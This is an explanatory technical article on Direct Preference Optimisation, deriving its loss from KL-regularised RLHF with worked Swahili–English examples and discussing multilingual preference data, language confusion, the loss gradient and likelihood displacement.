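# Direct Preference Optimisation: the objective, and how it is adapted to preferences across languages

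## What does a reader need to know about preference training and multilingual models?

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for most of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT. Researchers have since used DPO to adapt English-centred models to other languages. In some of this work the two responses are in different languages. For a question in Swahili, for example, the better response is in Swahili and the worse one is in English. *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues,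 2025) bases its method, CLO, on pairs of this kind.

### The probability of a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the response y:

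π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Kenya and the response is "It is Nairobi", three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The probability of the whole response is their product, 0.144. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and 200 tokens at 0.5 each give a product of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is awkward to compute with and hard to interpret. Practitioners therefore take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The sum is −1.61 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −1.94 for the Nairobi answer and about −139 for the 200-token response.

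A log-probability like −139 is hard to interpret alone, because longer responses tend to score lower. It is more useful when compared with another model's log-probability for the same response. If a second model gives "It is Nairobi" a probability of 0.288, twice the first model's, the two log-probabilities differ by log 2, or 0.69. DPO works entirely with log-ratios, which are differences of this kind between the policy in training and a frozen reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before training.

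### Learning from examples and from comparisons

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a base model that, when asked about the capital of France, continues with questions about Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by imitation. Trainers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each response. This is equivalent to minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the sum above with its sign flipped. The NLL of the Nairobi answer is 1.94, and it falls towards zero as the model gives those three tokens more probability. The loss excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write only the answers.

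Each SFT example gives one acceptable response and no information about what to avoid. Good examples are also expensive to write, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one. A preference pair records such a judgement as a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where w and l stand for winner and loser.

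To train on choices, one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical score, its reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the first wins with probability σ(1) = 0.73, so roughly 73 judgements in 100 should favour it. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt, and the derivation of DPO relies on this fact.

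The assumption is crude because it puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent a group of judges whose majority votes favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

### The three stages of RLHF

OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the standard recipe. Its first stage was SFT, on roughly 10,000 examples according to Lambert.

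In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates several responses to each prompt (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts here), people compare them, and trainers fit a reward model to the comparisons. A reward model is typically a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number instead of token probabilities. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Minimising the average loss over many pairs moves the model's scores towards values that fit people's choices.

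The third stage is the reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. Left to itself this tends to go wrong, because the reward model has seen a limited range of text and is only reliable near it. A policy can drift into responses that score well and read terribly. Lambert's examples of such drift include repeated text, floods of special characters and, aptly for this subject, switches of language. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

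maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference policy (the frozen SFT model), and β sets the size of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this formula it is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions match. A toy case helps. Suppose that only two responses to a Swahili question are possible, one in English and one in Swahili, and that the reference policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If training moves the policy to 0.5 each, the divergence is

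0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

If training goes further and reverses the original split, to 0.1 English and 0.9 Swahili, the KL divergence rises to 1.76. With β at 0.1, the penalty for the full reversal is 0.18 units of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than that. The order of the two distributions also matters. Averaging over the reference policy's responses would give 0.37 for the even split, not 0.51. RLHF averages over the trained policy's responses, so the heavy penalties fall on responses that this policy now favours and the reference rarely gave.

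The third stage takes the most computation. A response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so trainers cannot differentiate the reward through the text as they would with an ordinary loss. They have to generate responses, score them and work out which tokens to make more or less likely, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Generation is slow, and it has to continue throughout training because the policy keeps changing. The hardware must also run the reference policy and the reward model alongside the policy, and PPO normally adds a fourth network that predicts rewards. Rafailov and colleagues described the procedure as complex and often unstable.

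DPO keeps the first stage and replaces the other two with a single loss computed on a fixed set of preference pairs. It needs no separate reward model and no generation during training. According to Lambert, the method had little visible effect for some months after the paper appeared in May 2023. That autumn two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, showed that it worked well with a lower learning rate, and most open post-training then adopted it. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still wins out over simpler methods like DPO, though it requires far more infrastructure. A group adapting a small open model to Yoruba is unlikely to have that infrastructure, and DPO's lighter requirements matter most in such cases.

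### Why the preference data are mostly English

In the early years of RLHF, according to Lambert, open groups could not match data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Most of the public data are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively English. For general preferences, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Its authors knew of only one other open multilingual set of human preferences, OpenAssistant, which is mostly English and Spanish. Community Alignment adds Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, none of which is short of written text.

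The shortage of preference data is partly circular. Collecting preference pairs in Yoruba requires Yoruba prompts, judges who read Yoruba, and a model whose Yoruba responses are good enough to be worth comparing, but the purpose of collecting the data is to produce such a model.

Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource according to how much text exists for training. Lee and colleagues sorted their six languages by the amount of each in the pretraining data of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. They classed Chinese and German as high-resource, Korean and Indonesian as medium, and Swahili and Yoruba as low. The labels are relative. Krasnodębska and colleagues, who studied only European languages, class Polish and Czech as low-resource. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Swahili is the best resourced of 14 African languages and models perform best on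 it, while Wolof ranks near the bottom.

Swahili is no longer hard for the largest models. On the Kiswahili half of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which has 135 questions about the foundations of early-grade literacy, frontier models score above 90%. Accuracy falls steadily as models get smaller and need less memory, and the models small enough to run offline in a classroom do worst. Bilingual preference training mostly concerns these smaller models.

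Researchers usually get around the shortage by translating existing data. Lee and colleagues took 6,400 highly ranked English instruction–response pairs from OpenAssistant and translated them with M2M100, a 1.2-billion-parameter model. This produced parallel data, with each prompt and response in both English and the target language, without any work from speakers of that language.

Translating English preference data into other languages is cheap, but the quality depends on the translator. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash, averaged 91.0 on a translation-quality score for chains of high-resource languages. For chains of African and South American languages it averaged 75.4, and the next-best model scored 43.7. Even a faithful translation can carry over a bad answer. In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues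 (2025) object that such pipelines treat every English response as a good reference for the other languages, when many are not. *CAPO* (2025) avoids some of this by using pairs in which the rejected text is a raw machine translation and the chosen text is a human correction of it. These preferences reflect human judgement, but the dataset has just 100 examples for each of eight translation directions.

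### Language confusion

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with one Swahili question put to two of Meta's chat models. Llama 2 Chat failed to interpret it, while Llama 3 Chat gave a relevant answer, but in English. A model fine-tuned on 6,400 Swahili examples still struggled to produce a proper Swahili reply.

Llama 3's failure is an example of language confusion, which Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) defined in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* as a model's inability to answer consistently in the language the user wants. It can affect a whole response, some of its lines or single words. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) treats language confusion as more fundamental than a model's score on a task, because when a model answers in the wrong language, there is no answer in the right language to grade.

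Marchisio and colleagues measured how often models answer in the right language using the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which an automatic language identifier finds every line to be in the right language. Over 15 languages, with prompts written in the language of the expected answer, GPT-4 Turbo passed 99.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B Instruct passed 46.0%, with a rate of zero for Korean. On a subset of six languages, Llama 3 passed 94.7% of the time before instruction tuning and 12.1% after, so the tuning caused most of the failures.

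The same team then reproduced a milder version of the effect in their own model, Command R. The base model passed 86.2% of the time. SFT on English data alone lowered the pass rate to 77.8%, and English preference tuning after that lowered it to 74.3%. An SFT mixture with just one tenth of its data in other languages raised the pass rate to 98.3%.

Those models are old, and the next Llama release, 3.1, scored 99.0%, though the benchmark includes neither Swahili nor Yoruba. Smaller models still have this weakness. Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO to restore refusals of harmful requests in versions of Llama 3.1 that had been stripped of them. When they trained on English pairs only, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of answering in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70-billion-parameter model's rate stayed close to 100%.

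When a model slips into the wrong language, a token from the right language is often still among its most probable choices. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B at the points where a wrong-language token was among the candidates for the next token. The wrong-language token was the most probable choice 56.74% of the time, so always taking the top choice would not have solved the problem. Yet a token from the right language was among the top three in 99.29% of cases. Training such a model to prefer Swahili over English mostly means shifting probability between continuations that are already likely. A model trained on hardly any Yoruba may have no good Yoruba continuation to shift probability to.

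## How is the DPO loss derived from KL-regularised reward maximisation?

The objective in the third stage of RLHF has an exact solution, which gives the best policy in terms of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this formula to give the reward in terms of the policy, then substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting loss contains only probabilities that language models can compute.

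To illustrate each step, suppose a user asks a question in Swahili and only three responses are possible. Response y₁ answers correctly in English, y₂ answers correctly in Swahili, and y₃ is off topic. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, β is 1.

### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt x, the objective is

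J(π) = (average of r(x, y) over responses y from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The full objective averages J over prompts. An unrestricted policy can have any distribution for each prompt, independently of the others, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt. Each y is a complete response, treated as a single choice. *From r to Q* (2024) describes this as a bandit problem, meaning a reinforcement learning problem with one decision per episode. Individual tokens matter only later, when we compute π(y|x).

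In the example, leaving the policy unchanged gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1 with no penalty. Always giving the Swahili answer raises the average reward to 2, but the KL divergence is then log(1/0.3) = 1.204, so the score is 2 − 1.204 = 0.796, which is worse than not training. The best policy lies between these two.

To find it, note that the KL divergence is itself an average over responses from π, so the two terms combine:

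J(π) = average over y from π of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

average over y from π of [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

average over y from π of log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to one over all responses, as probabilities do. In the example they are 1.359, 2.217 and 0.2, which add up to 3.776. The remedy is to divide each of them by their total, the partition function:

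Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The values of π* are positive and add up to one, so π* is a proper probability distribution. Putting it in the denominator adds log Z(x) to the average, and subtracting log Z(x) again keeps the expression equal to what it was. The quantity to minimise is therefore KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Multiplying by −β gives back the original objective in a new form:

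J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The partition function depends on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can change only the second term. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore maximised only when π = π*.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
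|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁, correct, in English | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| y₂, correct, in Swahili | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| y₃, off topic | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |
| Total | 1 | | 3.776 | 1 | |

The optimal policy gives the Swahili answer 59% of the time. Its average reward is 1.534 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.205, so it scores 1.329, which is log 3.776, as the formula predicts. The new form of the objective also shows that any other policy falls short of this score by exactly its scaled KL divergence from π*, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out (using the reciprocal of the β used here). Always answering in Swahili has a divergence from π* of log(1/0.587) = 0.533, so it scores 1.329 − 0.533 = 0.796, as found above.

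*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula for π* with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising something under a constraint (here, that the probabilities sum to one). At the optimum, the reward after the penalty, r − β log(π/π_ref), must be equal for all responses. If one response had a higher value than another, moving a little probability to it from the other would raise the score. In the table, this quantity is 1.329 for the English answer (1 + 0.329), the Swahili one (2 − 0.671) and the off-topic one (0 + 1.329).

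The formula is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work, including a 2007 paper on robot control. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already applied it to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference policy as a prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. They also explain that the penalty is needed because, without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward, even if the reward function is perfect. Given a Swahili question with a hundred good Swahili answers, that policy would produce the same one every time.

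### Solving for the reward

RLHF uses the relationship in one direction, from a reward to a policy. DPO uses it in the other. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is β times the log-ratio, and the second is the same for every response to a given prompt. The two columns of probabilities in the table give log-ratios of −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329, and adding log Z = 1.329 to each recovers the rewards 1, 2 and 0.

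Z(x) is hard to compute. In the example it has three terms, but for a real model it is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰¹ possible responses of 200 tokens, and the sum needs the reward of each. One could estimate Z(x) from samples, but Rafailov and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation, which is why the formula for π* had been hard to use directly.

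The difference between two rewards can be computed without the unknown constant, because the constant appears in both log-ratios and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The log-ratio of y₂ minus that of y₁ is 0.671 − (−0.329) = 1, which equals the difference between their rewards. For y₁ and y₃, the result is −0.329 − (−1.329) = 1.

### Why the two responses must share a prompt

The Bradley–Terry model needs only reward differences. For two responses to the same prompt, substituting the expression for the reward gives

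P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ( [β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) + β log Z(x)] − [β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log Z(x)] )

= σ( β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) − β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) )

The two β log Z(x) terms cancel, and in the example the result is σ(1) = 0.73. The last line contains neither the reward nor the partition function. It gives the probability that a human prefers one response to the other, using only the ratio of each response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy.

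The Z(x) terms cancel only if they are the same in both brackets, which requires both responses to answer the same prompt. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) state this condition alongside a version of the identity in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as the reason that Z(x) disappears. Most accounts omit it because ordinary preference data always meet it.

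Z does not generally cancel when the two responses being compared answer different prompts. For example, a second prompt might have three responses with the same reference probabilities as before but rewards of 4, 5 and 3, each three points higher. Raising every reward by 3 multiplies every term by exp(3), and dividing by Z removes that factor, so the optimal policy and the log-ratios are the same as for the first prompt. When y₂ under the second prompt is compared with y₂ under the first, the formula without Z therefore gives a probability of 0.5. The true Bradley–Terry probability is 0.95, because the rewards differ by 3. This difference comes entirely from log Z, which is 4.329 for the second prompt and 1.329 for the first.

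The derivation does not require the two responses to be in the same language. A response is a sequence of tokens, and Z(x) sums over all such sequences, whether they are in Swahili, English or a mixture of the two. The example compares an English response with a Swahili one, and every step still holds. A pair with a Swahili prompt, a chosen response in Swahili and a rejected response in English is therefore as valid for DPO as a pair in one language.

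The derivation would break if we paired the Swahili answer to a Swahili prompt with the English answer to an English translation of that prompt. The two prompts are different strings x with different partition functions, even though a human reader may regard them as the same question, so comparing answers across them requires further argument.

The prompt in these formulas is everything the model conditions on, including any system instructions. A trainer may have obtained the English response by adding "answer in English" to the prompt, or taken it from another dataset. Either way, the cancellation holds as long as the training program computes the log-probabilities of both responses after exactly the same text. It fails if the added instruction stays in the prompt for only one response.

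### From the preference probability to the loss

So far the formula describes π*, the optimal policy for the true reward, and nobody has access to either. What trainers have is a set of recorded choices and a model with adjustable parameters, π_θ. DPO puts π_θ where π* was and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. This is maximum likelihood, the same principle that trainers use to fit a reward model. Minimising the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over the dataset, gives the loss:

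L(π_θ) = − average over (x, y_w, y_l) of log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The reward-model loss was −log σ(r_w − r_l). The DPO loss replaces the reward model's score with β log(π_θ/π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues therefore call the implicit reward. The quantity inside σ, called the margin, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

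Computing the margin takes four log-probabilities per pair. Suppose the policy has reached π*, and the Swahili answer is chosen and the English one rejected. The policy's log-probabilities for these answers are −0.533 and −1.022, and the reference policy's are −1.204 and −0.693. The log-ratios are 0.671 and −0.329, so the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for every pair.

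An example with 100 judgements between these two answers, 73 of them for the Swahili one, shows that maximum likelihood picks out the right policy. A policy with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.313 on each of those 73 judgements and 1.313 on each of the other 27, an average of 0.583. With a margin of zero the average is 0.693. With a margin of 3 it is 0.859, because the loss on the 27 minority judgements is now much larger. The average is lowest at a margin of 0.995, where σ equals 0.73. The minority judgements therefore stop the margin from growing too large. Preference datasets often have just one judgement per pair, and then the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin becomes.

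The same derivation works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on, choosing each remaining response with probability proportional to exp(r). In the example, the order y₂, y₁, y₃ has probability 0.665 for the first choice times 0.731 for the second, or 0.486. Every response in a ranking answers the same prompt, so exp(log Z(x)) is a common factor at each stage and cancels as before. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert notes that the ranking version is used far less in practice. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) extends DPO to graphs of preferences, in which some pairs of responses can be left unordered.

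### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping β log Z(x) from the reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). The rewards (2, 3, 1) are equivalent to the example's (1, 2, 0), with f equal to 1. Their first lemma is that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, because f(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Their second lemma is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. In the example, adding 1 to each reward multiplies each of the three terms in Z by e, so Z goes from 3.776 to 10.264 and the ratios that make up π* don't change.

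Equivalent rewards all lead to the same policy, so one member of each class is enough, and methods differ in how they choose it. Earlier RLHF work shifted the rewards to average zero for each prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) does something similar in its simplest setting, requiring the rewards for each prompt to sum to zero, which would turn (1, 2, 0) into (0, 1, −1). DPO in effect subtracts β log Z(x), which here gives (−0.329, 0.671, −1.329), the last column of the table.

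Rafailov and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that every equivalence class of reward functions has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. For any reward r with optimal policy π*, subtracting β log Z(x) gives an equivalent reward, because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. By the inversion formula, this new reward equals β log(π*/π_ref). So although DPO can only fit rewards of this form, it can represent any pattern of preferences that some reward function can represent.

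Another proposition shows that this member is unique. If two equivalent rewards both have the log-ratio form, for policies π and π′, and differ by f(x), then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) × exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be zero. This constraint therefore fixes the prompt-dependent term that comparisons leave undetermined in the reward.

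The choice of reward function within an equivalence class can still affect how well reinforcement learning runs, even though it does not change the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues argue that without the β log Z(x) term, PPO's gradient estimates can vary a lot from sample to sample and make training unstable. Practitioners can correct for this with the network that PPO trains to predict rewards, or by subtracting the reward of a human-written response. The DPO reward already includes this correction.

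These results are about which rewards and policies exist. Proving that training on a finite dataset will find the right policy requires stronger assumptions.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which has no ties and cannot fit majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 70% of the vote. Each result needs a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, but the three differences must add up to zero. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) constructs preferences over three responses that no log-ratios can reproduce. In that case there is a mixed policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, but DPO never selects it because the untrained reference policy has a lower loss. A standard reward model would fail on the same data, since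 this is a limit of Bradley–Terry rewards in general.

**The derivation requires a positive reference probability for every response**, because the log-ratio is undefined when π_ref(y|x) is zero. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, and it reaches its minimum whenever the second has probability zero. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the loss, even though it gives 90% of its probability to a response that the reference policy never produces and no judge has seen. The RLHF optimum gives that response probability zero, because it multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor.

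Language models normally meet the positivity condition, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. The example's third response also never appears in the data, which is a much more common flaw.

**Comparisons that cover the responses.** *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying π_θ(y_w|x) and π_θ(y_l|x) by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged. In the Swahili example, suppose the data compare only y₁ and y₂. Halving their optimal probabilities gives a policy of (0.180, 0.294, 0.526). Its margin between the two correct answers is still 1, so it has the same DPO loss as π*. Yet it is off topic more than half the time, and it scores 0.448 on the original objective, far below the untrained model's 1.1. Adding enough comparisons between y₃ and either of the other responses would rule out this policy,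 because the data would then fix all the reward differences.

RLHF can fail in the same way when every reference probability is positive. A reward model trained only on y₁ and y₂ can also give y₃ any score, and a high score would lead RLHF to the same bad policy. Xu and colleagues argue that the weakness is particular to DPO, and prove that the policies RLHF can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. But their proof that the subset is proper uses the example with a zero in the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optima, however few comparisons there are, if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and the network can represent the best policy.

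In practice, RLHF applies its KL penalty to whatever the policy generates during training, while DPO computes its loss only on the responses in the dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low.

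**The reference policy need not already be good.** Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that substituting π* into the Bradley–Terry model is valid only if π* gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and that DPO and RLHF otherwise have different objectives. The algebra does not support the first claim. If the reference policy in the example is changed to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), which strongly favours English, and the rewards stay the same, the optimal policy becomes (0.670, 0.260, 0.070). The English answer is still more than twice as likely as the Swahili one. But the log-ratios are −0.044 and 0.956, so their difference is still 1, the preference probability is still 0.73, and the substitution is still exact.

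Yang and colleagues are right about the consequence, though, which matters for language adaptation. The optimal policy raises the probability of the Swahili answer, relative to the reference policy, by the amount the rewards justify. If the reference policy favours English strongly enough, a policy can be optimal and still answer mostly in English. RLHF with the same reward, reference policy and β has the same optimum.

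The derivation places no restriction on the policy class, so π can be any distribution over responses, separately for each prompt. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a policy tabular, because it could be written as a table with an entry for every prompt and response. A real network has far fewer parameters than that table has entries, and changing its probability for one response changes its probabilities for many others. If the network can still represent the log-ratios that match the true reward, then minimising the DPO loss on enough data generated by the Bradley–Terry model gives the RLHF policy. Otherwise, minimising the loss gives the closest fit the network can represent, which depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

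## What does training on the DPO loss do to the model?

DPO training widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. In practice, it often also makes the chosen response less likely, because of the gradient of the loss.

### The gradient and its weight

For one pair with margin m, the loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin is β times the difference between two log-ratios. The reference policy is frozen, so its log-probabilities vanish on differentiation, and the gradient of m is β[∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]. Multiplying the two gives

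∇L = −β × σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Gradient descent steps against this gradient, so each pair pushes the parameters in a direction that favours the chosen response and another that disfavours the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pair pushes.

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95, so training concentrates on pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate. The formula above follows the main text of their paper, since Appendix A.4 mistakenly swaps the two responses, which would give the most weight to pairs that need no correction.

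The weight depends on policy-to-reference ratios, not raw probabilities, a distinction that *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also draws. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's probabilities agreed with the preference labels only 55.9% of the time after DPO.

Yang and colleagues add that the weight shrinks before the policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. Suppose the reference policy makes a rejected English answer e²⁰ times as likely as the chosen Swahili one. When training has made the two equally likely, the margin at β = 0.1 is 2 and the weight is 0.12, about a quarter of its starting value. Training can continue past that point, but more slowly.

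### Computing the loss

For each preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues' PyTorch code takes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. For each model, it subtracts the rejected response's log-probability from the chosen response's. It then subtracts the reference model's difference from the policy's, multiplies by β and applies −log σ. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so a trainer can calculate them once and store them.

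The policy takes up most of the memory during training because, unlike the reference policy, it needs gradients and an optimiser. For a model with 8 billion parameters in 32-bit precision, Gopalan and colleagues list 29.9 GiB for the weights, the same amount for the gradients and 59.8 GiB for the optimiser's running averages.

The table compares an untrained policy with two trained ones, all at β = 0.1.

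| | Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Policy A | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Policy B | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

Under policy A, the chosen response has become about 7 times more likely and the rejected one 20 times less likely, as one would hope. Under policy B, the chosen response has become about 148 times less likely and the rejected one 22,000 times less likely. The two policies have the same loss, even though policy B has moved the lost probability to responses outside the pair.

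### Likelihood displacement

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used statements from a dataset called Persona. A model replies to each statement with one token that indicates whether it agrees. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

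| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved probability to variants such as a lower-case "yes", which does no harm. Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" moved it to "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long responses, interference between training examples or the initial fine-tuning. But displacement occurred here with a single training example and one-token responses, and the results were similar in models that had skipped the fine-tuning.

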